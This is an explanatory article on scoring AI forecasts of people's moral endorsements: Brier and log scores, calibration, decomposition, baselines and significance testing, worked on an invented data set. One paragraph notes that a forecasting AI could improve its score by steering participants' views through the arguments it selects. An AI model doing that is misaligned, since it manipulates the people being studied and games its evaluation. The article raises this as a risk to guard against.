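# Scoring forecasts of which moral verdicts people will endorse on reflection: scoring rules and baselines

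## What is being forecast, and how the Brier and logarithmic scores grade it

An endorsement forecast is a stated probability that a particular person or group will accept a given moral verdict at a set later time or after a set process of reflection. Suppose an AI system gives an 80% chance that a study participant, asked again in six months, will endorse the verdict "It is wrong to lie to a dying relative to spare her distress". Six months later, the researchers ask her and grade the forecast against her answer. The average grade over many such forecasts measures how well the system predicts people's later moral judgments. Comparing it with the average grade of simple predictors, such as one that assumes people will answer as they do today or one that assumes they will answer as most people do, shows whether the system predicts any better.

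Meteorologists developed much of the method for scoring forecasts by working on predictions of rain, and it applies almost unchanged to predictions of moral verdicts. The outcome is harder to define, however. People seldom disagree about whether it rained, but "she endorses the verdict on reflection" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to determine whether she does.

### Fixing the outcome

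The outcome is what the researchers later record the participant as judging, under a measurement rule that they fix in advance. For the 80% forecast the rule has to cover at least these points:

- The exact wording of the verdict. The same person may accept that such a lie is "wrong" and deny that it is "always wrong", so the forecaster and the participant have to see the same sentence.
- Who judges: this participant, a randomly drawn adult, or some share of a panel.
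- What counts as reflection. Six months of ordinary life, an hour with the best arguments on each side and a weekend of group discussion are different treatments, and a sensible forecaster might give a different probability for each.
- The date of the second interview.
- The answer scale, and where on it endorsement begins. On a seven-point scale of agreement, a participant who answers 5 endorses the verdict under one cut-off and fails to endorse it under another.
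- What happens to people who answer "undecided" or never answer at all.

The treatment of missing and undecided answers can change the result considerably. Suppose 100 people answer, of whom 60 endorse, 25 reject and 15 are undecided. The endorsement rate is 60% if "undecided" counts as a failure to endorse, and 71% if the researchers set those 15 answers aside. Dropouts are a harder problem, because nobody knows what they would have answered. If 100 people start the study, 80 return and 56 of the 80 endorse, the rate among those who returned is 70%, but the rate among all who started could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. The simplest remedy is a conditional forecast, which applies only to people who return and is not scored for anyone else. But if the people most unsettled by the reflection are also the most likely to drop out, the study loses the cases that would have been hardest to forecast.

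Both scores are calculated from a probability and a recorded answer, so they don't measure whether the verdict is right. A forecaster in 1750 who gave a 97% chance that a certain slave trader would still think his trade permissible a year later would very probably have earned an excellent score. Some philosophers tie rightness to what people would accept after ideal reflection, with full information and no mistakes of reasoning. Even on that view, a survey answer six months later is weak evidence of what people would accept under those conditions, and inferring one from the other requires an argument beyond the scores.

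### The two scores

Write p for the stated probability of endorsement, and let y be 1 if the participant endorses the verdict and 0 if she does not. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between them:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

logarithmic score = −ln p if she endorses, −ln(1 − p) if she does not

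For both scores, lower is better and zero is perfect. The forecast of 0.8 gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the participant endorses the verdict and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if she does not. Its logarithmic score is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 in the first case and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 in the second. A single score is very weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because even when 80% is the right probability, the forecast gets the worse score one time in five. Evaluators therefore average scores over many forecasts.

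The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau. His *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) added up the squared differences over every category of outcome, so a forecast of rain had one term for "rain" and another for "no rain". His score runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern figure on a yes/no question, so the 0.04 and 0.64 above would be 0.08 and 1.28. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which form each one uses.

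*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the logarithmic score back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, with logarithms to base 2, the score is the number of bits the forecaster learns when the event occurs. If the system gave endorsement a probability of 80%, an endorsement provides 0.32 bits and a refusal provides 2.32. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their formulas have the opposite sign from the ones here.

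### Propriety: why the honest report is the best report

Brier worried that forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them could "hedge" by reporting whatever number was likely to earn a good grade instead of what they believed. He wanted a scoring rule that gave them no reason to hedge. Such a rule is called proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to Good's paper and the term, apparently, to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

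The proof for the Brier score takes three lines of algebra. Let q be the true chance that the participant endorses the verdict, and let the forecaster report p. With chance q the report costs (1 − p)², and with chance 1 − q it costs p². The expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= q − 2pq + p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from the event's uncertainty and does not depend on the report, so it remains even when the forecaster knows q exactly. The other term, (p − q)², is the penalty for misreporting and is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who does not know the true chance can read q as her own degree of belief, and the same algebra shows that reporting q minimizes her expected score. If an AI system's evidence supports 0.8 but it reports a more decisive 0.95, its expected Brier score rises by (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225, from 0.16 to 0.1825.

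For the logarithmic score the expected cost of reporting p is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Subtract from this the expected cost of reporting q itself, and what remains is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when p = q, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. So the logarithmic score is strictly proper too. In the example of the inflated 0.95, the expected logarithmic score rises from 0.500 to 0.640.

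Absolute error, the distance between p and y, does not reward honest forecasts, though it can seem a more natural choice than squared error. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1 unless q is exactly one half. If q = 0.7, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. One who reports 1 has an error of 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three times, an average of 0.30. Any forecaster who thinks endorsement more likely than not therefore gets the best expected score by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery prove the corresponding result for forecasts of real-valued quantities, where the "linear score" (the probability density that the forecaster gave to what happened) is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

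The percentage of correct guesses is probably the most common measure in studies of AI prediction. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper, which means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misreporting their probabilities, but misreporting does not always lower it. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as a guess of "endorses" and earn the same credit, so the measure does not show whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right.

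All these proofs assume that the forecaster cannot affect q, which is a safer assumption for rain than for moral opinion. An AI system may change q if it also selects the arguments a participant reads or lets her see its forecast. The term q(1 − q) falls from 0.16 at q = 0.8 to about 0.01 at q = 0.99, so the system has an incentive to make people's answers more predictable, which would improve its score without improving its forecasting. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the forecasts sealed and keeping the forecaster out of the reflection process.

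### Confident misses

Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster who always reported the true probability would get the best expected score under either. Real forecasters do not know the true probability, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that two proper rules can then rank the same pair of forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Forecasting platforms' practice does not settle which rule is right, since Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0 and 1.

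| Stated probability of endorsement | Brier, she endorses | Brier, she does not | Logarithmic, she endorses | Logarithmic, she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 2.996 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | unbounded |

As the probability given to an outcome that fails to occur rises from 0.95 to 1, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit. A single failed forecast of 1 therefore makes a forecaster's average logarithmic penalty infinite, however well she did on the other questions. In practice, evaluators prevent this by clipping extreme probabilities. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which deals with AI agents' confidence in their own work, raises every probability below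 one in a million to that value and applies the same limit at the top of the scale. Clipping matters for AI systems because, as the same paper notes, the confidence they state in words often clusters near 0.95 or 1.00. It keeps the average finite, but the average can then depend heavily on a rather arbitrary limit. The penalty for a failed forecast of 1 is 13.8 with a limit of one in a million and 4.6 with a limit of one in a hundred. A well-calibrated forecast of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.50, so one such failure at the one-in-a-million limit weighs as much as more than 27 of those forecasts.

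Defenders of the logarithmic score think that confident misses deserve this penalty. *The problem with the Brier score* considers an event with a true chance of 0.1 and two forecasters, who report 0 and 0.25. The forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score because it is off by 0.1 and the other by 0.15, even though it treats an event that happens one time in ten as impossible. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty, so 0.25 scores better. The paper concludes that the Brier score encourages forecasts of very small or zero probability and that forecasters should not rely on it. The example also supports Waghmare and Ziegel's point about rankings, since more data would never bring the two rules into agreement about this pair.

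The same contrast appears away from the extremes. Suppose the true chance is 0.8, and compare reports of 0.9 and 0.7. Both are off by 0.1, and both add 0.01 to the expected Brier score. The expected logarithmic score rises by 0.044 for the report of 0.9 but by only 0.026 for the report of 0.7. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, in general, when two forecasts are equally wrong on either side of the truth, the less confident one gets the better logarithmic score. If the true chance is q, a small error of size e adds e² to the expected Brier score, whatever the value of q, and roughly e²/(2q(1 − q)) to the expected logarithmic score. These formulas follow from the sensitivities that *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) tabulates. The increase in the logarithmic score is about 2e² when the true chance is one half and more than 10e² when it is 5%.

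Which score is better depends on how people will use the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery make this precise, building on work by the statistician Mark Schervish. If many users each act once the stated probability passes their own threshold, a proper score for yes/no questions amounts to a weighted total of the losses they suffer from bad forecasts. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, so it suits users who act on very small or very large probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the logarithmic score where a forecast will trigger an alarm and overconfidence may lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence does less harm. Few decisions seem likely to depend on whether a participant's chance of endorsing a moral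 verdict is 0.99 or 0.999.

Another reason to prefer the Brier score for moral judgments is that the recorded answers are noisy. People misread items, click the wrong box, or answer differently on a bad day without having changed their minds. Suppose a system is 99% sure, with good reason, that a participant's settled view is to endorse a verdict, and one recorded answer in twenty is reversed. The chance of a recorded endorsement is then 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941. A system that still reports 0.99 raises its expected Brier score by about 4% over the best attainable, and its expected logarithmic score by about a quarter. If the task was to forecast the recorded answer, the system has made a real mistake and should be penalized, but an evaluator who wants to know how well a system understands people's moral thinking does not want the ranking to depend on how well it guessed the rate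 of slips.

A related problem arises with real-valued outcomes. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) defines a robust score as one that stays bounded whatever the outcome, and shows that a few outliers can make the average logarithmic score favour models with needlessly wide predictions. A yes/no answer opposite to a near-certain forecast has much the same effect, though it is not an outlier in quite the same sense. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* speculates that a few enormous losses could also make people in training too timid to state high confidence.

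The Brier score is the better main measure for endorsement forecasts. The logarithmic score is also worth reporting, with the clipping limit announced in advance, because a large gap between a system's rankings on the two scores is a quick sign that it assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 too often.

### One person or a whole group

Suppose a forecaster knows that 70% of a group will endorse the verdict but knows nothing about the individual members. Her best forecast for each member is 0.7. Her Brier score is 0.09 for each member who endorses the verdict and 0.49 for each who doesn't, which averages to 0.21 across the group. If the researchers had instead asked her what share of the group would endorse it, she would have used the same knowledge to answer 70%, with no error. The 0.21 is the q(1 − q) from the proof above, and it measures her uncertainty about which members will endorse the verdict.

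Brier's paper contains the same arithmetic. It rained on three of the ten occasions in his table, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, or 0.21 on the modern one. The forecasts he lists scored better, at 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale), because they were generally higher when it rained.

A forecaster can be better than another at predicting individuals but worse at predicting the group's share. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.9 to each person who will endorse and 0.3 to each person who will not. Her average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.034, far better than the first forecaster's 0.21. Yet her forecasts average 0.72, which is two percentage points above the group's actual share, while the first forecaster's average was exact.

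A study therefore has to say which kind of forecast it grades, and scores for different kinds should not be compared directly. If an AI system predicts that 70% of a group will endorse a verdict and the true share is 64%, its squared error is 0.0036. That looks much better than a Brier score of 0.21 for forecasts about individuals, but the two are not comparable. The Brier score does apply to "Will a majority of this group endorse the verdict?", because the answer is yes or no. But if each of 200 members has a 70% chance of endorsing it, independently of the others, a majority is almost certain, and a forecaster can get a near-perfect score with little insight into anyone. If the forecaster instead assigns probabilities to a whole range of possible shares, the evaluator needs a rule for continuous quantities, the continuous ranked probability score.

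The right unit to forecast depends on the use. A legislature that wants to know where public opinion will settle needs the share of people who will endorse a verdict. A claim that an AI adviser can predict what a particular user would think after reflection is about one person, so accurate forecasts of group shares do not support it.

### More than two answers

Researchers can keep "undecided" as a separate answer instead of merging it with another. The forecaster then gives a probability to each answer, and Brier's original formula applies unchanged. It adds up the squared differences between each answer's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the participant chose that answer and 0 if she did not. The logarithmic score also applies unchanged, since it depends only on the probability given to the answer she chose.

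Neither rule takes any notice of order. Suppose the answers run from "reject" through "undecided" to "endorse", and two systems make these forecasts for a participant who goes on to endorse the verdict:

| | Reject | Undecided | Endorse | Multi-category Brier | Logarithmic | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.511 | 0.17 |
| System B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.511 | 0.25 |

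The Brier and logarithmic scores are the same for both systems, although A put most of its remaining probability next to the right answer and B put most of it at the far end of the scale. The ranked probability score distinguishes them. It replaces each probability with a running total from the bottom of the scale, does the same for the outcome, and sums the squared differences. A's running totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and those for an outcome of "endorse" are 0, 0 and 1, so A's score is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. B's score is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

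In effect, the rule breaks the scale into yes/no questions ("Will her answer be 'reject'?", "Will it be 'undecided' or lower?") and adds up their Brier scores. With two possible answers there is one such question, so the ranked probability score is the ordinary Brier score, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes. The ranked probability score is also proper, according to *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts* (Wilson, 2008). Some authors divide the total by one less than the number of possible answers, which would halve the figures in the table without changing the ranking.

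Statisticians and forecasters disagree about whether a near miss deserves credit. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, which favours the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and point to atmospheric scientists who disagreed and therefore devised scores that take distance into account. The atmospheric scientists seem to have the better case when answers lie on a scale of agreement. If a participant strongly agrees, a forecast of mild agreement reflects a better understanding of that person than a forecast of strong disagreement. But this argument requires the answers to have a real order. "Neither agree nor disagree" sits in the middle of a scale, whereas "don't know" may come from someone who has never considered the question or from someone whom the arguments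 have pulled hard in both directions. The multi-category Brier score is therefore the safer choice when a questionnaire offers "don't know".

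## Calibration, resolution and skill in a worked set of 200 forecasts

An average Brier score of 0.212 may be impressive or poor, depending on how predictable the cases were and on what a simple rule would have scored on them. An invented data set makes this concrete. Forty people each judge five moral verdicts from a list of 20, which gives 200 person–verdict pairs. An AI system states a probability that the person will endorse the verdict in six months' time, and the researchers then ask her again. People end up endorsing the verdict in 120 of the 200 pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, the AI uses only three probabilities:

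| AI's forecast | Pairs | Later endorsed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 20 | 0.33 |

### The calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of endorsement against the forecast probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve lies on the diagonal, because people endorse 20% of the verdicts she gives a 20% chance, and likewise for every other probability. The AI's curve runs through (0.2, 0.33), (0.6, 0.60) and (0.9, 0.80). It rises, so people endorsed a larger share of the verdicts that the AI gave a higher chance. But it is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence. People endorsed a third of the verdicts that the AI gave a 20% chance, and rejected 20% of those it gave a 90% chance, twice the 10% that its forecasts implied.

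### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score is the sum of three terms, one each for calibration, resolution and the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. His derivation was long, but a short one needs only the algebra from the proof that the Brier score is proper.

Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let group k contain a share w_k of all the cases, with forecast p_k and observed frequency o_k, and let ō be the frequency of endorsement over all cases. The observed frequency o_k takes the place of the true chance q in the earlier proof, so the group's average score is

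(p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)² + Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k)

The first sum is the calibration error, the average squared distance between the curve and the diagonal. To split the other sum, write o_k(1 − o_k) as o_k − o_k². The weighted average of o_k is ō, and the weighted average of o_k² is ō² plus the variance of the group frequencies around ō. So

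Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ w_k(o_k − ō)²

The last sum is the resolution, and ō(1 − ō) is the uncertainty. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) follows the same route, crediting the first step to Sanders and taking the other from the law of total variance. For the AI,

calibration error = 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.333)² = 0.0093

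resolution = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0.333 − 0.6)² = 0.0373

uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Brier score = 0.0093 − 0.0373 + 0.24 = 0.212

Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value means worse calibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses the clearer names miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

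Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration error and the resolution are each a difference between average scores. Replacing the AI's forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with the observed frequencies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.333 lowers the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.203. That drop of 0.0093 is the calibration error, which measures how much the AI could improve its score by relabelling its forecasts, without learning anything new about anyone. The resolution is the difference between 0.203 and 0.24, the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency. It measures how well the AI separates likely endorsers from unlikely ones.

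Resolution ignores direction, though. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time has the highest possible resolution, because her forecasts still separate the two outcomes perfectly. If the AI's software had swapped "endorse" and "reject", so that 0.9 came out as 0.1, resolution alone would not reveal the mistake. It would still be 0.0373, while the calibration error would be 0.273 and the Brier score 0.476.

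### Perfect calibration without information

A forecaster who says 0.6 for all 200 pairs has a calibration error of zero, since people endorsed 60% of the verdicts and her calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. Her resolution is also zero, because her forecasts don't distinguish between pairs, so her Brier score of 0.24 equals the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states the general rule that a useful forecaster must score lower than the uncertainty term, which requires her resolution to exceed her calibration error. The AI meets this condition, with a resolution of 0.0373 and a calibration error of 0.0093.

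A more useful forecast can be less well calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration is worse, because one of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% of them rather than the 10% she forecast. Yet her forecast is more useful, and it has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

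The uncertainty term also limits what one can conclude from a raw score. If 95% of people endorse each verdict in a study, a forecaster who always says 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than the AI's 0.212, without any insight into individual people. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues warn against comparing Brier scores across sets of questions with different base rates. They add that contested questions dominate the average in a mixed set. With 50 questions at even odds and 50 on events with a 5% chance, perfect foresight about all the rare events lowers the average only to about 0.125, while a modest improvement on the even-odds questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, lowers it to about 0.10. Similarly, a good average on a list of moral verdicts that runs from "torturing animals for fun is wrong" to "eating animals is wrong" would mostly reflect the contested items.

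### Calibration estimates from small samples

Each of the AI's three probabilities could be compared with at least 60 answers. Real systems give probabilities such as 0.72 in one case and 0.735 in the next, so evaluators usually have to sort forecasts into bins before calculating frequencies, and the number of bins affects the result considerably.

With too few bins, errors in opposite directions cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that the calibration error of the true binned curve never exceeds that of the full curve. In the extreme case, an evaluator who put all 200 of the AI's forecasts into one bin would find no calibration error, because the forecasts average exactly 0.6, the same as the overall frequency of endorsement.

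With too many bins, chance makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Among n_k answers with a true probability p, the squared difference between the observed frequency and p averages p(1 − p)/n_k. If these differences are weighted by each bin's share of the answers and added up, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used the AI's three probabilities would have an average calibration error of about 0.0025. If her forecasts had a similar spread but filled 20 bins of ten answers each, the figure would be about 0.016, which is higher than the overconfident AI's 0.0093. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) also derives an upward bias that grows with the number of bins divided by the number of cases.

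The problem is serious at this sample size. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier, drew 200 cases at a time and sorted them into 15 bins of equal width. Over a million repetitions, the standard method systematically produced large calibration errors. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the method can make the worse-calibrated of two systems look better. Using bins with equal numbers of cases reduced the bias, and so did subtracting from each bin an estimate of the error due to chance. That subtraction lowers the AI's calibration error from 0.0093 to about 0.0062. Resolution needs a similar correction, because the observed frequencies of groups with the same underlying probability will differ a little by chance. CORP avoids the choice of bins by merging neighbouring forecasts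 until the observed frequencies never fall as the stated probabilities rise.

For a study with a few hundred answers, it seems best to report the Brier score as the main result and calibration as a diagnostic, using only a few bins, which the researchers choose in advance.

### Skill against two baselines

A skill score divides the forecaster's score by a baseline's score on the same cases and subtracts the result from one. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, a tie with the baseline gives 0, and there is no lower limit. Against the base-rate baseline the AI's skill is

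1 − 0.212/0.24 = +0.12

So the AI's forecasts are about 12% better than those of someone who knows only that 60% of answers are endorsements. That is a weak claim, because anyone who has just interviewed the participants knows much more, including what they think now.

Suppose the person began in agreement with the verdict in 130 of the 200 pairs and in disagreement in the other 70. Of the 130, 108 ended in endorsement, and of the 70, only 12 did. Suppose also that an earlier study of other people had found that 83% of those who accepted a verdict still accepted it six months later, while 17% of those who rejected it had come to accept it. (How stable real moral judgments are is an empirical matter, and these figures are as invented as the rest.) The persistence baseline then gives 0.83 to everyone who agrees now and 0.17 to everyone who disagrees. It scores 0.141, and the AI's skill against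 it is

1 − 0.212/0.141 = −0.50

The AI's score is 50% higher (worse) than that of a rule that asks people what they think and assumes they will mostly keep the same view. Perfect relabelling would still leave the AI with a worse score than the rule, at 0.203, so its forecasts lack resolution.

Skill in real forecasts also depends on the baseline, though to a smaller degree. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperature whose average error was 0.138 on the continuous ranked probability score. Always forecasting the historical distribution scored 0.22, while a fitted persistence forecast scored 0.18, because temperatures had been rising and last summer was a better guide than the long-run average. The forecasts' skill drops from 0.37 to 0.23 when persistence replaces the historical distribution as the baseline. For this reason, Siegert says the base rate is often a poor reference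 and recommends using whatever forecast people would fall back on if the system under test were unavailable. For moral verdicts, the natural fallback is surely the person's present view.

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, go further. They prove that under any proper score of the usual averaged kind, forecasters with no knowledge at all can get different scores depending on which uninformed number they state, so there is no single zero point from which to measure skill. They suggest either demanding that a system beat the best of the unskilled forecasts or dropping the word "skill" and printing the scores side by side:

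| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (0.6 for everyone) | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| AI | 0.212 | 0.625 |
| Persistence, stated as 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.141 | 0.456 |
| Persistence, stated as 1 and 0 | 0.170 | infinite |

The last row shows why evaluators have to state a baseline as probabilities. The persistence baseline, "people will judge as they judge now", assigns every forecast a probability of 1 or 0. It is wrong in 34 of the 200 pairs, so its Brier score is 34/200 = 0.17 and its logarithmic score is infinite. Clipping forecasts to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 brings its logarithmic score down to 0.79, but the comparison is still misleading. The AI appears to beat persistence comfortably, with a skill of +0.21, because the clipped baseline assigns 99% confidence to a rule that is right 83% of the time.

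The baseline's probabilities should also come from separate data. If an evaluator takes the base rate from the same 200 answers she is scoring, the baseline benefits from hindsight. With one fitted number the advantage is trivial, about 0.001 on the Brier score, but it grows quickly as more numbers are fitted. If all 20 verdicts were equally popular, at 60%, a baseline that used each verdict's own frequency among its ten answers would score 0.216 on average, compared with 0.24 for forecasting 60% every time. This gain from hindsight is nearly as large as the AI's lead over the base rate.

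A further reason, from Jolliffe and Stephenson, is that the skill score is no longer proper, except in the limit of very large samples, if the baseline's score depends on the outcomes under test. Dividing by ō(1 − ō) gives extra weight to samples in which people's answers were lopsided, so a forecaster can improve her expected skill by shifting her probabilities towards the outcomes in such samples. If the base rate comes from earlier data, the divisor is constant, and she maximizes her expected skill by reporting the probabilities she believes.

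### Whether the difference is more than luck

The AI trails persistence by 0.071 and leads the base rate by 0.028. To judge whether either gap would survive in a new sample, one has to compare the forecasters pair by pair, which requires knowing how the AI's forecasts and people's starting views went together:

| Starting view | AI's forecast | Pairs | Later endorsed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
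| Agrees | 0.9 | 66 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Agrees | 0.6 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 |
| Agrees | 0.2 | 24 | 17 | 0.71 |
| Disagrees | 0.9 | 14 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Disagrees | 0.6 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Disagrees | 0.2 | 36 | 3 | 0.08 |

The difference for each pair is the AI's Brier score minus the baseline's. If someone agreed with a verdict at the start and later endorsed it, and the AI had given that a probability of 0.2, the AI scores 0.64, persistence scores 0.029 and the difference is 0.611. The average of the 200 differences is the gap of 0.071, and their spread gives the standard error of that average. Economists divide the average by its standard error in what they call the Diebold–Mariano test.

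Taking the difference between two forecasters' scores on each case removes the luck they share, such as a run of participants whom nobody could have predicted. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data. The gain is larger when the forecasters tend to fail on the same cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in tests of language models, pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Here the AI and persistence mostly fail on different people, so pairing only reduces the standard error from 0.026 to 0.023.

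If the 200 answers were independent, the AI's deficit against persistence would be 3.1 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. Its lead over the base rate would be only 1.5 standard errors (0.028 with a standard error of 0.018), so the skill of +0.12 could well be luck even under this generous assumption.

The 200 answers are not independent, however, because they come from only 40 people. A participant who converts to a religion between the interviews may reverse several of her judgments together, and a forecaster who misread her will be wrong about all of them. If each person's five answers always changed together, 200 answers would hold no more information than 40. Answers about the same verdict are also dependent, since a newspaper scandal related to it could sway everyone who was asked about it.

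Clustered standard errors allow for this. The ordinary formula adds the squares of the deviations from the average difference. The clustered formula also adds the products of deviations for every two answers in the same cluster, so answers whose errors move together count as less evidence. Miller found that on DROP, a test with many questions about each reading passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

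When answers share both people and verdicts, clustering by one of them is not enough, as *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) explains. The usual remedy adds the variance clustered by person to the variance clustered by verdict and subtracts the unclustered variance, which would otherwise count twice. Suppose the score differences correlate at 0.2 between two answers from the same person and at 0.1 between two answers about the same verdict. Each answer shares its person with four others and its verdict with nine, so the variance grows by a factor of

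1 + 4 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.7

The 200 answers then carry about as much information as 74 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.023 to 0.037, and the AI's deficit against persistence shrinks from 3.1 standard errors to 1.9, just short of the conventional threshold. Even quite small correlations are enough to make the AI's deficit probable rather than clear. If the researchers had used 200 different verdicts, with each person still judging five, the factor would have been 1.8 with no extra interview questions.

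Whether to cluster by verdict depends on the claim. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) argues that two-way clustering is justified when the researchers sampled, or assigned treatments, in clusters along both dimensions. A company that says its AI predicts people's moral judgments in general is treating the 20 verdicts as a sample from all the verdicts it might have used, so it needs to cluster by both person and verdict. A hospital that cares only about its own 20 questions on end-of-life care has sampled only people, so it needs to cluster only by person.

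No formula of this kind accounts for an event that affects everyone at once. A war or a court ruling between the interviews could shift all 200 answers in one direction, and a forecaster who had predicted that shift would appear very skilled. Paleka and colleagues describe this danger for forecasts of political events, where a single election result may decide dozens of questions. They propose testing the forecaster over several separate periods.

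### Information that the baseline lacks

The AI's forecasts scored much worse than the persistence baseline, but they contained information that the baseline leaves out. Among people who agreed at the start, endorsement fell from 89% to 80% to 71% as the AI's forecast fell, and among those who disagreed it fell from 36% to 20% to 8%. Someone who already knew everyone's starting view could therefore have predicted better by also using the AI's forecasts.

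Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, set out the formal test. Regress the outcome, coded 1 or 0, on both forecasts together:

outcome = a + b × (baseline's forecast) + c × (AI's forecast)

If c is zero, the baseline "encompasses" the AI, meaning that a combination of the two does no better than the baseline with its own best adjustment. If c is reliably above zero, the AI adds information. On the invented data the fitted equation is

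outcome = −0.12 + 0.89 × (persistence) + 0.31 × (AI)

The coefficient of 0.31 would have a standard error of about 0.1 if the answers were independent, so the AI does seem to add something, though the same warning about clusters applies. The combined forecast scores 0.134, only about 5% better than persistence alone. Even this overstates the gain, because the weights were fitted to the same data used for scoring, and an evaluator should confirm the gain on new cases.

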